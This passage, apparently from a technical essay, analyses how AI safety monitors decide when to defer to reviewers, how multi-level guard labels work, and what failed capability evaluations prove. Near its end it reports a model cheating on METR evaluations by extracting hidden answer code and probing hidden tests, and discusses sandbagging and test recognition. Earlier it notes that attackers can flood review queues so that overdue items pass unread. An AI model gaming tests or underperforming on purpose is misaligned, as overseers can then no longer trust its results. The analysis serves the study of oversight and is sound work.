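The usual method for deciding when to decline comes from machines that read print. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, looked for the way to recognise badly printed characters that incurred the lowest penalty, and allowed the machine to reject a character instead of naming it. In the simplest version, a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and a rejection carries a penalty of c. The best policy, which *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states as Chow's rule, is to reject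 whenever the most likely answer has a probability of 1 − c or less. If the penalty for a rejection is a fifth of the penalty for an error, the machine should answer only when the most likely answer has a probability above 80%.

A safety monitor needs two limits instead of one, because a miss costs more than a false alarm. Suppose that a review costs d and always finds the truth. Clearing an item costs p × C_miss on average, blocking it costs (1 − p) × C_FA, and reviewing it costs d. The cheapest policy is therefore:

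- clear if p < d / C_miss
- block if p > 1 − d / C_FA
- review anything in between

With the earlier costs of 10 for a false alarm and 1,000 for a miss, and a review that costs 1, the operator should clear below 0.1%, block above 90% and review the rest. (If a review cost more than about 9.9, there would be no items worth reviewing, and the single threshold of 0.99% would return.)

These limits change the earlier decision about the running example. The 92,530 requests that the guard labelled "safe" have a residual risk of 0.5%. That was low enough to clear them when the only alternative was to block them, but it is five times the new limit. Reviewing them all would cost 92,530, whereas clearing them would cost 460,000 because of the 460 misses among them. The flagged requests, of which 7.2% are harmful, should also go to review, which would cost 7,470, compared with 69,300 for blocking them.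 Reviewers would then read all 100,000 requests, and the guard would not decide any of them.

Even the safest part of the traffic needs review. Without the 4,000 borderline requests, the "safe" group contains 160 misses in 88,530 requests, or 0.18%, which is still above the lower limit of 0.1%. If a review cost 2 instead of 1, that limit would double to 0.2%, and the guard could clear those 88,530 requests, leaving 11,470 to review. According to *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021), Chow showed in 1970 that the reject rate and the error rate both change monotonically with the cost of rejecting, so raising that cost never leads to more reviews or fewer errors.

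### When reviewers can read only some of the items

At one minute per request, 100,000 reviews would fill about 208 eight-hour shifts. Few operators have that many reviewers, so they usually have to decide how to allocate a fixed number of reviews. Chow's 1957 paper included a rule that minimises errors for a given rejection rate. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes a later rule that also weights the two kinds of error.

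Suppose the reviewers can read 5,000 requests out of every 100,000.

| Policy | Reviews | Harmful requests passed | Harmless requests blocked | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard alone | 0 | 460 | 6,930 | 529,300 |
| Guard, plus review of 5,000 random "safe" requests | 5,000 | 435 | 6,930 | 509,300 |
| Guard, with borderline requests blocked | 0 | 160 | 10,630 | 266,300 |
| Guard, plus review of all 4,000 borderline and 1,000 flagged requests | 5,000 | 160 | 6,002 | 225,020 |
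| Review of everything | 100,000 | 0 | 0 | 100,000 |

Choosing which requests to review matters far more than reviewing itself. Reviewing a random sample of the "safe" requests is useful for measuring the miss rate, but it finds only about 25 of the 460 misses. The operator could get 86% of the improvement in the fourth row without reviewers, by moving the threshold and blocking the borderline requests. The reviewers mainly help by releasing the borderline requests that are harmless.

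The saving from one review is the cost of the best decision without it, minus the price of the review:

saving = min(p × C_miss, (1 − p) × C_FA) − d

A review saves the most at the two-label threshold, where the chance of harm, p, is 0.99% and the saving is 8.9. At a 50% chance of harm, where the monitor is least sure, a review saves only 4, because blocking is the obvious choice there and has a low expected loss. Sending reviewers the items closest to 50% therefore wastes some of their time when misses are much worse than false alarms.

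A fixed threshold also doesn't adjust to the backlog. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) reports that platforms typically use one fixed threshold to remove a post and another to send it for human review, though congestion delays the reviews. If 6,000 items a day fall between the thresholds and reviewers can handle 5,000, the queue holds 30,000 items after 30 days, and a new item waits six days for review.

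*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose limit depends on the length of the queue. The system either accepts a language model's answer or refers it to experts, and the penalty for a referral includes the delay it will cause. Suppose experts finish one item per round with probability μ, and each waiting item adds a penalty of h per round. Clearing a queue of b items then carries a total penalty of h × b(b + 1) / 2μ, so one more item adds h(b + 1) / μ. With h at 0.01, μ at 0.5 and 99 items already waiting, a referral adds 2. The full penalty for a review rises from 1 to 3, and the limit for clearing an item rises from 0.1% to 0.3%. The system can therefore clear a request unread when the queue is long, even if it would have sent the same request to a person when the queue was short. This is efficient but hard to explain to anyone it harms.

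### A second model that checks the guard

Researchers judge an abstaining system by its coverage, the share of items it decides itself, and its selective risk, the error rate among those items. A good system decides the items it would get right and abstains on the rest. Hu found that sending reviewers the half of the test items on which the model was least confident cut the error rate on the rest from 13.6% to 4.4% for Qwen2.5-32B, but only from 32.2% to 24.7% for OLMo-2-7B. The reductions differ because Qwen's confidence scores rank its errors below its correct answers more reliably than OLMo's do. Rabanser (2025) explains in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* why calibration alone can't fix a poor ranking.

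Many commercial guards don't provide a confidence score. CorrectGuard, which Faulkner and colleagues built at Microsoft, uses a second model to estimate the probability that a guard's verdict is right, based on the user's text and the verdict. They trained this model only on labelled public data because it is intended for services whose privacy terms forbid staff to read what users write. To simulate unfamiliar traffic, they trained it on 12 of their 13 datasets, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset.

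In a test of three guard models, Granite Guardian missed 59% of harmful items, GPT-OSS-Safeguard 49% and Qwen3Guard 46%. The best detector of their errors was GPT-5.4, a general model, with ten labelled examples in its prompt. One version of this detector caught 61% of Qwen3Guard's wrong verdicts, and 57% of the verdicts it flagged were in fact wrong. Reversing every flagged verdict would have raised Qwen3Guard's accuracy from 68% to 79%, although the gain appeared on only 6 of the 13 datasets.

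GPT-5.4 returned only a yes or no, which can't be used to rank verdicts from most to least doubtful. To decide when to abstain, Faulkner and colleagues therefore used smaller models that produce a probability. With no abstention, 33% to 44% of the guards' verdicts were wrong. When the system abstained until only 15% of the remaining verdicts were wrong, it kept 37.5% to 52.0% of all verdicts, depending on the guard. At a 10% error rate, it kept 23.8% to 36.1%. A stricter variant, in which even the second model is given only a scrambled fingerprint of the text, kept 14.4% of one guard's verdicts at the 10% error rate and under 2% of the other two guards'.

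The second model can separate better verdicts from worse ones on unseen data. But a 15% error rate is high for decisions that nobody will review, and the operator still needs somewhere to send the other 48% to 62.5% of verdicts.

The percentages also don't carry over to a live service. In the running example, the guard gets 7,390 of 100,000 verdicts wrong, or 7.4%, so it would meet the 10% limit without abstaining at all. Only 460 of those errors are misses, but they account for 87% of the total cost, and selective risk counts misses and false alarms equally. An operator who cares about "safe" verdicts should set a separate error limit for them.

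Choosing the threshold is even harder. Faulkner and colleagues could find the score that corresponded to a 15% error rate because they had labels for the test data. An operator who isn't allowed to read the traffic has no labels, and can't rely on the scores themselves to give the error rate, because even the best-calibrated combination was off by about 21 percentage points on average. Faulkner and colleagues therefore recommend using the scores to rank verdicts, not to estimate accuracy.

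In this setting, a person can't review the doubtful items either. The suggested alternative is a stronger, more expensive automated evaluator, where privacy terms allow it. Chow's assumption that a review finds the truth then no longer holds, because the evaluator has its own miss rate, which the operator can't check by reading the text.

### Learning when to call a moderator

If people are allowed to read the content, a system can learn from their past decisions when to ask them. In *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026), a language model decided whether a text or video broke a moderation policy. It could answer yes or no, or give one of two "inconclusive" answers, one for missing evidence and one for an unclear policy. A small statistical model then used the probabilities behind the answer, the language model's reported confidence and any "inconclusive" answer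 to estimate how likely the decision was to be right. If the estimate fell below a threshold, the item went to a human moderator.

Of about 900 test decisions by gpt-4o-mini, 150 of them wrong, the learned rule escalated 148 for review, while the best simple confidence rule escalated 331. The published scores imply that about 105 of the 148 were real errors, compared with 117 of the 331. The learned rule therefore caught nearly as many errors with fewer than half the reviews.

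Bachar and colleagues report that the expected cost fell from $132 to $38, but this exaggerates the benefit. Their formula adds the cost of each error that gets through and subtracts the cost of each error that a reviewer catches, so every catch counts twice. Trusting every answer cost $127, or about $0.85 per error, and they put the cost of a review at about 64% of the cost of an error. If each error is counted once, the 45 remaining errors cost $38 and the 148 reviews cost $80, for a total of $118, which is 7% less than trusting every answer. The simple rule would cost about $207, far more than having no reviewers.

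At those prices, a review is worth its cost only if the answer is more than 64% likely to be wrong. About 71% of the answers escalated by the learned method were wrong, just enough to justify the cost of reviewing them, compared with 35% of those escalated by the simple rule. But the cost of an error was based on projected losses of business when customers leave. Including harm to the people who see the content would have made many more reviews worthwhile.

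The learned rule's advantage was also less consistent on 1,500 short videos in 12 languages. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the rule was worse at ranking errors than simple confidence. The rule also needs labelled decisions to learn from. Asking the language model to reason step by step made it more confident without making its confidence more accurate.

### Errors that never reach the queue

A rule that refers doubtful items can't catch errors the monitor makes with high confidence. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested three released detectors of prompt injection on several kinds of attack. When a detector missed an attack, it scored it as harmless with an average confidence between 99% and 100%. A rule that referred everything below 97% confidence would have caught none of these misses.

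The thresholds partly explain this. Biswas set them to flag only 1% of ordinary harmless prompts, which put them between 0.4% and 2.8%, so any missed attack necessarily scored as at least 97% safe. But low scores weren't confined to the missed attacks. On one set of attacks, a detector's scores were off by an average of 91 percentage points, while its calibration error over attacks and harmless items together was only 6 points. An operator who checked only the combined figure would have expected the referral rule to work. Qwen3Guard may have the same weakness, given how often Lek and colleagues found it wrong with over 90% confidence.

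Chow's rule, which declines to judge when the most likely class has a probability below a set threshold, is optimal only if the probabilities are right, and they are less likely to be right on unfamiliar inputs. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that estimation errors can make a single threshold suboptimal, and proposed one for each class. This would let an operator require more certainty for "safe" than for "unsafe", but no threshold can separate a missed attack from a harmless message if both get the same score.

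Nor will such a system correct itself from its own reviews. Saketos and colleagues point out that an accepted answer never gets a label, so a system that becomes too optimistic about one confidence level stops referring it and never learns of the mistake. Their remedy is pessimism. The system starts by assuming that every confidence level is always wrong, and then uses the lowest accuracy that the reviews so far still allow. If n reviews at some level have all confirmed the answer, and the system expects T queries in total, that accuracy is

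exp(−(ln T + ln ln T) / n)

With 50,000 queries, 20 correct answers in a row justify assuming an accuracy of only 52%. Justifying 99.9%, to match the 0.1% limit in the running example, would take about 13,200 in a row. Such pessimism is burdensome when harm is rare, and an operator who can't sustain it should at least keep auditing a random sample of the confident "safe" verdicts.

### Reviewers who miss things

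People who do receive an item may still get it wrong. If reviewers catch a share r of the harmful items they read, reviewing is cheaper than clearing only when

p × r × C_miss > d

For the 92,530 "safe" requests, r has to be above 20%. The testers in Anthropic's study fell short of that, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands at the start of a session and about 5% after 50 prompts. With reviewers like that, reading every cleared request would not be worthwhile. Trained moderators who have no other task should do much better than people interrupted while coding. But they would still read about 200 harmless requests for each harmful one, and long runs of harmless items seem to wear attention down.

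Sending more cases to human reviewers can make each review worse because they tire. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) accounts for this when deciding which cases to defer. It models a reviewer whose accuracy changes with the amount of work already done, and sets lower and upper limits on the workload. An operator can estimate the change in accuracy by slipping items with known answers into the queue at different hours.

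### When no reviewer answers

Abstention protects people only if someone handles the abstained items. In the model by Saketos and colleagues, when the queue is full, the system cannot refer an item, so it returns the language model's answer. If a safety monitor did the same, it would clear the items it was unsure about whenever the queue was full.

Abstaining can improve a monitor's reported figures without making the system safer. Suppose the guard abstains on the 4,000 borderline requests, nobody reads them, and the software lets them through after an hour. Only 160 of the 88,530 requests labeled "safe" are now harmful, so the guard's reported residual risk falls from 0.50% to 0.18%, but all 460 harmful requests still get through. An operator should therefore calculate the risk over every request the software let through, whatever its label.

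If no reviewer answers, the monitor can only block or clear a request, so the two-label threshold should decide. The monitor should block the borderline requests, where the risk is 7.5%, and clear the others. If all 92,530 requests went unanswered, this default would produce a loss of 197,000, less than half the loss from clearing them all. Blocking them all would produce twice the loss of clearing them all. The default must also depend on the type of harm. With the earlier threshold of 0.01% for weapons help, almost any request that raised a doubt on that subject should stay blocked until someone has read it.

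Before the review queue fills up, the operator has to decide how long a held item can wait and what happens to it if nobody reviews it in time. Attackers have a reason to test this default, since anyone who learns that overdue items pass automatically can flood the queue with odd but harmless requests and wait for a harmful one to pass. Holding an item instead of blocking it works well when a delay does little damage, as with an agent's request to delete an old backup. In a live chat, a user who has waited ten minutes has probably left, so holding the request is as bad for them as refusing it.

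## Does a third label help?

When an item is neither clearly safe nor clearly unsafe, a system can hold it for a reviewer, or give it a third label and handle it automatically right away. Several guard models have such a label, but it can mean different things, and the right response depends on which one applies.

A mild insult is certainly harmful, but only slightly, so a middle label for it means moderate severity. A question about growing a dangerous bacterium probably comes from a student but would be very serious if it didn't, so a middle label there means moderate likelihood. People disagree about whether to allow an explicit story about two adults, even though it is neither mild nor hard to interpret. *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that X permits properly labelled adult content while some Reddit communities restrict it.

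More information about the user would help with the bacterium question but not with the story, which needs a decision from whoever runs the site. None of these meanings is the same as abstention, which means the judge is uncertain. The operator can't tell from a single middle label which problem an item has.

### Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* defines content as "controversial" if its harmfulness depends on context or may be judged differently across applications. The report calls the label a level of severity, but this definition is based on policy disagreement. The label can apply in any of the guard's nine categories of harm, which range from violence to copyright.

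The Qwen Team had few examples of controversial content, so it generated the labels automatically. It split the training data into two halves and trained two classifiers on each half, using different mixes of safe and unsafe examples so that one classifier was stricter than the other. Each pair then labelled the half it had not trained on. Items on which the two classifiers disagreed became "controversial", and a larger model later helped to correct errors in the labels. (The report contradicts itself about which mix produced the stricter classifier, but the rule is the same either way.)

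In the training data, "controversial" meant that an item was close enough to a classifier's decision boundary for a change in the training mix to move it to the other side. This may be a fair proxy for disagreement between people, but text can also fall near the boundary because it is vague or because the model handles the language poorly. Two similar classifiers can also agree on something that people dispute.

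An operator can count "controversial" as unsafe, which the Qwen Team calls strict mode, or as safe, which it calls loose mode. For the largest version of the guard, switching from strict to loose raised the F1 score for prompts from 68.9 to 82.8 (out of 100) on the ToxicChat test set but lowered it from 91.4 to 76.0 on Aegis. For English replies, the two modes never differed by more than about six points. The Qwen Team suggests that labels vary more between test sets for prompts because some test sets label a borderline prompt safe, on the assumption that the model will answer it safely, while others label it unsafe so that it is stopped at the source.

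Strict and loose mode perform almost equally across the seven English prompt sets, averaging 86.2 and 86.3. The report's headline average of 90.0 uses whichever mode scored higher on each set. An operator could match that only by knowing in advance which mode suits its own policy. With either mode fixed, the guard would average slightly less than PolyGuard, an older competitor, which averages 87.0.

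The Qwen Team also trained a medium-sized version without the third label. It averaged 85.8, compared with 85.6 and 85.1 for the two modes of the three-label version. The third label therefore didn't make the guard better on average at separating harmful prompts from harmless ones, but it gave the operator a second cutoff to choose from, which added about ten points on the two most permissive test sets.

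Loose mode is risky in some languages. On RTP-LX, a multilingual set of prompts, switching from strict to loose mode lowered the largest guard's F1 score from 92.1 to 74.8 in English and from 88.4 to 43.5 in Arabic. Counting "controversial" as safe can only remove flags, so the lower scores must come from additional misses. The much larger fall in Arabic suggests that the label there partly reflects the model's weaker grasp of the language. An operator who treated "controversial" as a matter of taste would clear a lot of plainly harmful text.

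### Aegis and "needs caution"

In *AEGIS*, an NVIDIA project, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2024) had 12 people label conversations between people and a language model, with at least three annotations for each conversation. Annotators could choose a middle label, "needs caution", for ambiguous cases. The researchers then trained a "defensive" guard that treated these cases as unsafe and a "permissive" guard that treated them as safe.

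| Test set | Defensive, F1 | Permissive, F1 | Defensive, ranking score | Permissive, ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.844 | 0.847 |
| ToxicChat | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.699 | 0.703 |
| Aegis | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.941 | 0.941 |

The ranking score (the area under the precision-recall curve) measures how well a guard orders items from least to most harmful, regardless of the cut-off between safe and unsafe. The two guards have almost identical scores, so how they treat "needs caution" mainly moved the cut-off.

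The defensive guard also had an advantage on the Aegis test set. According to *Lightweight Safety Guardrails Using Fine-tuned BERT Embeddings* (2024), the evaluation always counts ambiguous items as unsafe. The set has 639 unsafe items and 148 ambiguous ones, so a permissive guard that followed its training exactly would miss 19% of the "unsafe" items.

For the next version of the dataset, *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) reported 29,048 examples labelled by people. Most annotators chose "safe" for 10,196 of them and "needs caution" for 3,840. The researchers trained only permissive guards, so they counted both groups as "safe". More than a quarter of the human-labelled "safe" examples (3,840 of 14,036) were therefore ones that most annotators had labelled "needs caution".

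The instructions to annotators also mix different meanings of a middle label. Annotators should choose "needs caution" if they aren't sure whether a text is toxic or don't have enough context, which makes the label a judgement of likelihood. But the researchers justify the label by saying that users of a gaming assistant would tolerate dark humour better than business users would, which makes it a matter of policy. Someone who receives "safe" from the finished guard can't tell whether similar training examples were harmless, unclear or merely acceptable to gamers.

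### Scores and cut-offs

A numerical score gives the operator more thresholds to choose from. Ding and colleagues' guard, FlexGuard, rates each item from 0 to 100. The scale has five equal tiers, from "benign" to "extreme", and an operator can flag everything that scores at least 20, 40 or 60, depending on how strict its policy is.

The researchers tested it on 2,000 prompts that people had sorted into the five tiers with a language model's help. They also tested the largest Qwen3Guard in both its modes, and with a separate cut-off on its underlying probability for each policy. The table gives F1 scores for prompts.

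| Guard and setting | Strict policy | Moderate policy | Loose policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, "controversial" counts as unsafe | 82.6 | 71.4 | 54.8 |
| Qwen3Guard, "controversial" counts as safe | 58.0 | 64.7 | 66.7 |
| Qwen3Guard, separate cut-off for each policy | 83.0 | 75.2 | 67.1 |
| FlexGuard, separate cut-off for each policy | 84.0 | 83.1 | 78.3 |

F1 scores are best compared within each column, because F1 depends on the share of harmful prompts, which is half under the strict policy but only a quarter under the loose one. For prompts, adjusting Qwen3Guard's cut-off worked at least as well as using its third label under every policy. The adjustment helped most under the moderate policy, for which neither mode sets the cut-off in the right place. For replies, however, loose mode beat the adjusted cut-off under all three policies.

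FlexGuard's lead is probably somewhat inflated, because its training scores and the test's tiers come from the same scoring rules. Those rules also mix severity with likelihood. They start from a severity level and adjust it for how clear the user's intent is and how vague the wording is, so a vague request for something terrible could score the same as a plain request for something minor.

The scale also keeps the safe/unsafe split from its source datasets. Ding and colleagues adjusted the training scores so that items marked safe in those datasets fell between 0 and 40, and items marked unsafe between 40 and 100. One of the datasets was Aegis 2.0. If their copy followed NVIDIA's permissive mapping, no "needs caution" item could score above 40.

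A program that acts on one cut-off has only two outcomes, however fine the scale. With the cut-off at 40, scores of 41 and 94 have the same effect, and so do scores of 39 and 0. The Qwen Team merged its own labels in this way when it used the guard to train another model. In one version of the training, a reply received a reward of 1 if the guard labelled it safe and 0 if the guard labelled it unsafe or controversial.

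A middle label changes what happens to an item only if the software has a third action for it. Ding and colleagues' instructions to the model that scored their training prompts list four actions: answer normally for scores up to 40, answer with a warning up to 60, refuse but offer a lawful alternative up to 80, and refuse outright above that. But their tests measured only whether FlexGuard flagged an item.

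A third action could reduce the total harm from the 4,000 borderline requests in the running example, 300 of which are harmful. With the values used earlier, clearing all 4,000 would do 300,000 units of harm and blocking them all would do 37,000. Suppose the chatbot could instead give a limited answer, with general facts but no instructions, that does 50 units of harm when the request is harmful and 2 units of harm to the user when it is harmless. The total would then be 300 × 50 + 3,700 × 2 = 22,400, well below the total for blocking. If the limited answer did 100 units of harm for each harmful request, the total would be 37,400 and the operator might as well block.

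### Do people use the extra stages?

A person who receives the label decides how many possible responses there are. Engineers have studied this with likelihood alarm systems, which add one or more warnings between silence and a full alarm.

*Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, by Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, describes a 2014 experiment in which 44 master's students ran a simulated chemical plant. The students ordered chemicals by subtracting three-digit numbers. At the same time, they had five seconds to decide whether to repair each container that an automatic check had flagged, using only the colour of the light and its message. Of 100 containers, 30 were faulty. All three versions of the check gave 68 alerts and 32 green lights, but they divided the alerts differently.

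| System | Alert | Number of alerts | Share that were correct | Alerts acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two stages | Red | 68 | 43% | 38 |
| Three stages | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Yellow | 52 | 29% | 12 |
| Four stages | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Amber | 18 | 50% | 12 |
| | Yellow | 34 | 18% | 1 |

Students made the fewest wrong decisions with four stages and the most with two. The improvement came from fewer needless repairs. Going by the response counts, students missed about 14, 12 and 10 faults with two, three and four stages, but these differences were not statistically significant.

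With four stages, students acted on only one of the 34 yellow warnings, so they treated yellow almost the same as green. Yet about six of those 34 containers were faulty, compared with about one of the 32 that got a green light. Wiczorek and colleagues suspected that the students had reduced the four stages to two.

Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2019) tested this suspicion in *Do we really need more stages?* with 60 students, 59 of whom they could analyse. They used nearly the same task and added a fourth system with only two stages. It showed red whenever the four-stage system would show red or amber, and green otherwise. Its alarms were right 69% of the time. With the four-stage system, 10 of 14 students ignored nearly all yellow warnings, and at least half acted on nearly all amber ones. Many students therefore used the four-stage system much like the new two-stage one.

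The new two-stage system did best. Its users missed fewer faults than any other group, even though the system missed more faults than the other systems did. If it gave as many alerts as the red and amber lights in the earlier experiment, about 7 of its 66 green lights were wrong, compared with 1 of 32 for the others. Its users acted on every alarm and did nothing when the light was green, so they added no errors of their own. Students with the more sensitive two-stage system ignored many true alarms.

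These results don't mean that a safety filter should flag less. The students lost two points for either a missed fault or a needless repair. With equal penalties, the two-label rule sets the threshold at 50%, so it is correct to ignore a warning that is right 18% of the time. If a miss were a hundred times worse than a needless repair, the threshold would be about 1%, and ignoring yellow would be a serious mistake. The advantage of fewer alarms also depends on people losing trust in frequent ones, so it doesn't apply to a program that blocks every flagged item.

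Adding more stages soon stops helping. Balaud and Manzey (2015), in *The more the better?*, compared alarms with three, four and five stages in a study of 48 participants. Four and five stages both led to more correct decisions than three, but did not differ significantly from each other. The benefit may also be smaller when people can check the alarms themselves. Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey, in *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, let participants check alarms against other information and found no advantage for staged alarms when checking became more demanding. Someone supervising a coding agent is often in that position, since they can open the file but doing so takes time.

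### What the lowest label claims

In the plant experiments, the extra stages split the alarm into levels but kept a single green light. *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (Zhou, 2026) split the all-clear too. Students searched X-ray images of bags for knives, guns and other forbidden items, with advice from a simulated detector. In one condition the advice was "Danger" or "Safe". In another, it could also be "Warning" or "Possible safe" when the case was less certain.

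When 90% of the detector's judgements were correct, students did significantly better with two labels than with four. With four, they did worse than the detector would have done alone. In the study's design, 2 of 9 "Possible safe" bags contained a forbidden item, compared with 1 of 57 "Safe" bags, so the distinction was useful, although Zhou argues that it adds little when a system is nearly always right. The students seem to have used this information badly, but there were only six people at each level of reliability, and a larger study could easily give a different result. At 70% and 80% reliability, the two formats didn't differ significantly.

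The "Safe" label was also wrong less often with four labels, when 1 of 57 "Safe" bags contained a forbidden item (1.8%), than with two, when 3 of 66 did (4.5%). Zhou changed the number of labels and the wording together, so the study can't isolate the effect of the wording. None of the experiments described here tested that directly, which would mean giving two groups the same cleared items from the same AI guard, labelled "safe" for one group and "no policy match found" for the other, and counting how often each group checked further.

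The possible wordings can still be compared by what they claim.

| Label | What it claims | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| "Safe" | The item will do no harm | It covers harms that nobody checked for |
| "Clean" | The item contains nothing malicious | A reader may take it as permission to use the item |
| "No policy match found" | No rule on a particular list applied | A reader may assume that the list is complete |
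| "Not flagged by this test on this date" | One version of one test raised no objection | It is also true if the test never ran |

"Safe" is the strongest label, but documents describing guard models often give it a narrower meaning. The Qwen Team defines it as content that is generally considered safe in most scenarios. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025), which describes NVIDIA's video-generating models, lists the kinds of prompt that its Aegis filter blocks and says that anything else "is considered safe from the prompt-filtering standpoint". The list includes violence, weapons and profanity but omits privacy, although Aegis has a category for it. "No policy match found" would describe a prompt about someone's private life more accurately than "safe".

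Weaker wording is equally true of an item that the guard never read, so a careful label must say that the check finished, as in "checked against policy 4 on 5 December, no match". Even then, people who see the same sentence a hundred times a day will probably stop reading it, and a program that stores only true or false will discard the wording.

### The case for two labels

A program often has to act immediately and has only two options. One version of Qwen3Guard checks a reply as the chatbot writes it, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each token, the software can let the reply continue or interrupt it. In the Qwen Team's tests, two consecutive tokens labelled either unsafe or controversial were enough to flag the reply, so it didn't matter which of the two labels a token got. FlexGuard writes out its reasoning before it gives a score, which takes longer than producing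 one word.

Finer labels are also harder to apply consistently. When Ding and colleagues had a language model propose one of the five tiers, it agreed with the human labels on 69.9% of prompts and 63.2% of replies. In a separate comparison, the model's scores followed much the same order as the human tiers (a rank correlation of about 0.8), so many of the disagreements were probably between neighbouring tiers. An operator who needs only one cutoff can ignore most of those. But forcing annotators to choose between two labels leaves the difficult cases unsettled and removes the record of which ones they found difficult, as happened when "needs caution" became "safe".

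The best argument for two labels is that they make someone responsible for deciding how to treat borderline content. A guard that returns "controversial" leaves that decision to the operator, who may never make it. A programmer who writes "block if unsafe" has chosen loose mode, perhaps without knowing that the guard has a third label, while writing "pass if safe" selects strict mode. With a two-label guard, whoever set the threshold made the choice. That may still be a supplier whose policy the operator has never read, so the operator has to find out where the threshold is. A two-label guard can also store its score with the verdict so that reviewers can find items that only just passed.

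## What follows when a capability evaluation finds no danger?

A capability evaluation produces one verdict on a whole model, so an operator can't audit it as they would a guard model, by reading a sample of the items it cleared. Testers have the model attempt a dangerous task, often only ten or so times. If every attempt fails, the developer may release the model without the safeguards that a more capable one would need. The failures put an upper limit on how often the model could succeed, but that limit is higher than most people would guess, and it applies only if the test resembled real use.

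### How much ten failures prove

Suppose a model succeeds at a task with probability s on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − s)^n. The 95% upper bound on the success rate is the value of s that makes this chance exactly 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With any higher success rate, the testers would have seen at least one success more than 95% of the time.

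| Failed attempts, with no successes | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

A model that fails all ten attempts at a task may be unable to do it, but it could also have a success rate of 25%. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found a similar rate on "The Last Ones", its simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. If its true success rate was 30%, it had only a 2.8% chance of failing all ten. With just three attempts, the chance of failing every one would have been 34%.

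Attackers can also try more than once. After n failed attempts by testers, the upper bound on the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in k attempts is 1 − 0.05^(k/n). When k equals n, this is 95%, so ten failures give almost no assurance against someone who can make ten attempts. To lower the bound to 5%, testers need about 58 failures for every attempt the attacker might make.

A count of successes also leaves out how close the model came. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps over its ten attempts. If it had never finished the full attack, the upper bound on its success rate would have been 26%, the same as for a model that always stopped at step 3. If the steps succeeded independently, a model that was 90% reliable on each step would finish the whole attack 3.4% of the time, while one that was 98% reliable would finish it 52% of the time. Real steps aren't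 independent, and an agent can retry a step that fails, but a modest improvement in reliability on each step can still greatly increase how often a model finishes the attack.

### Effort, cheating and test recognition

The bound allows only for chance. It assumes that the testers and the model both made a full effort, that the tasks represent the real danger, and that later users will have no better tools. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to perform at its best. It includes writing good prompts, supplying tools, allowing enough time and sometimes fine-tuning, which is further training on the task.

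Refusals can hide a capability, since a model that declines to write an attack may still be able to write one. OpenAI (2023) committed in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous capabilities, to testing models without safeguards, including versions fine-tuned for the misuse in question. AISI also runs its cyber tests with safeguards off.

More attempts can't make up for poor elicitation. Suppose a developer thinks, before testing, that there is a 20% chance a model has a dangerous capability. A model with the capability would succeed in 30% of attempts, and one without it would always fail. After ten failures, the probability that the model has the capability drops to 0.7%. But suppose there is also a 25% chance that some flaw in the test, such as a missing tool, would make even a capable model fail every time. Ten failures then leave a probability of 6.3%,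 and 300 failures still leave 5.9%. Improving the test until the chance of such a flaw is 5% would reduce the probability to 1.9% after only ten failures.

Allowing for the possible flaw can change the decision. If missing a dangerous capability is a hundred times as bad as adding unnecessary safeguards, the two-label rule sets the threshold for clearing a model at a 0.99% probability that it has the capability. A developer who ignored the possible flaw would put that probability at 0.7% and clear the model, but one who allowed for the flaw would not clear it even after 300 failures.

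When a model cheats on an evaluation, it is unclear whether the attempt should count as a failure. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. It detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer, and in others it used its intermediate submissions to reveal hidden tests. The measured task length depended heavily on how METR counted these attempts.

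Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 30 and fails 20. Its success rate is 50% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 71% if the testers leave those tasks out. Testers can't tell from these figures how many of the 30 tasks the model could have solved honestly. The cautious choice for an all-clear is to assume it could have solved them all. METR adds that the testers' prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so the cheating rate isn't a fixed property of the model.

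A model may also perform worse in a test than it would in real use, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's revised *Preparedness Framework* (2025) says testers can either find an elicitation method that overcomes the sandbagging or use a conservative upper bound based on results without sandbagging. Both remedies require someone to notice the sandbagging, which is difficult because a model that deliberately fails a hard task looks much like one that can't do it.

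To sandbag selectively, a model has to recognise that it is being tested, and current models sometimes do. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes remarked during safety tests that it thought it was being tested. Testers who rely on such remarks will miss any recognition that the model doesn't write down. Recognition doesn't prove that a model held anything back. It is a greater problem for tests of how a model chooses to behave, because a model that knows it is being observed has an obvious reason to behave well. In a test of hacking skill, by contrast, the model would have to hide an ability that its instructions ask it to use. Fine-tuning the model to succeed at the task gives some protection against hidden ability, and against prompts too weak to bring the ability out.

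### OpenAI's four levels become two

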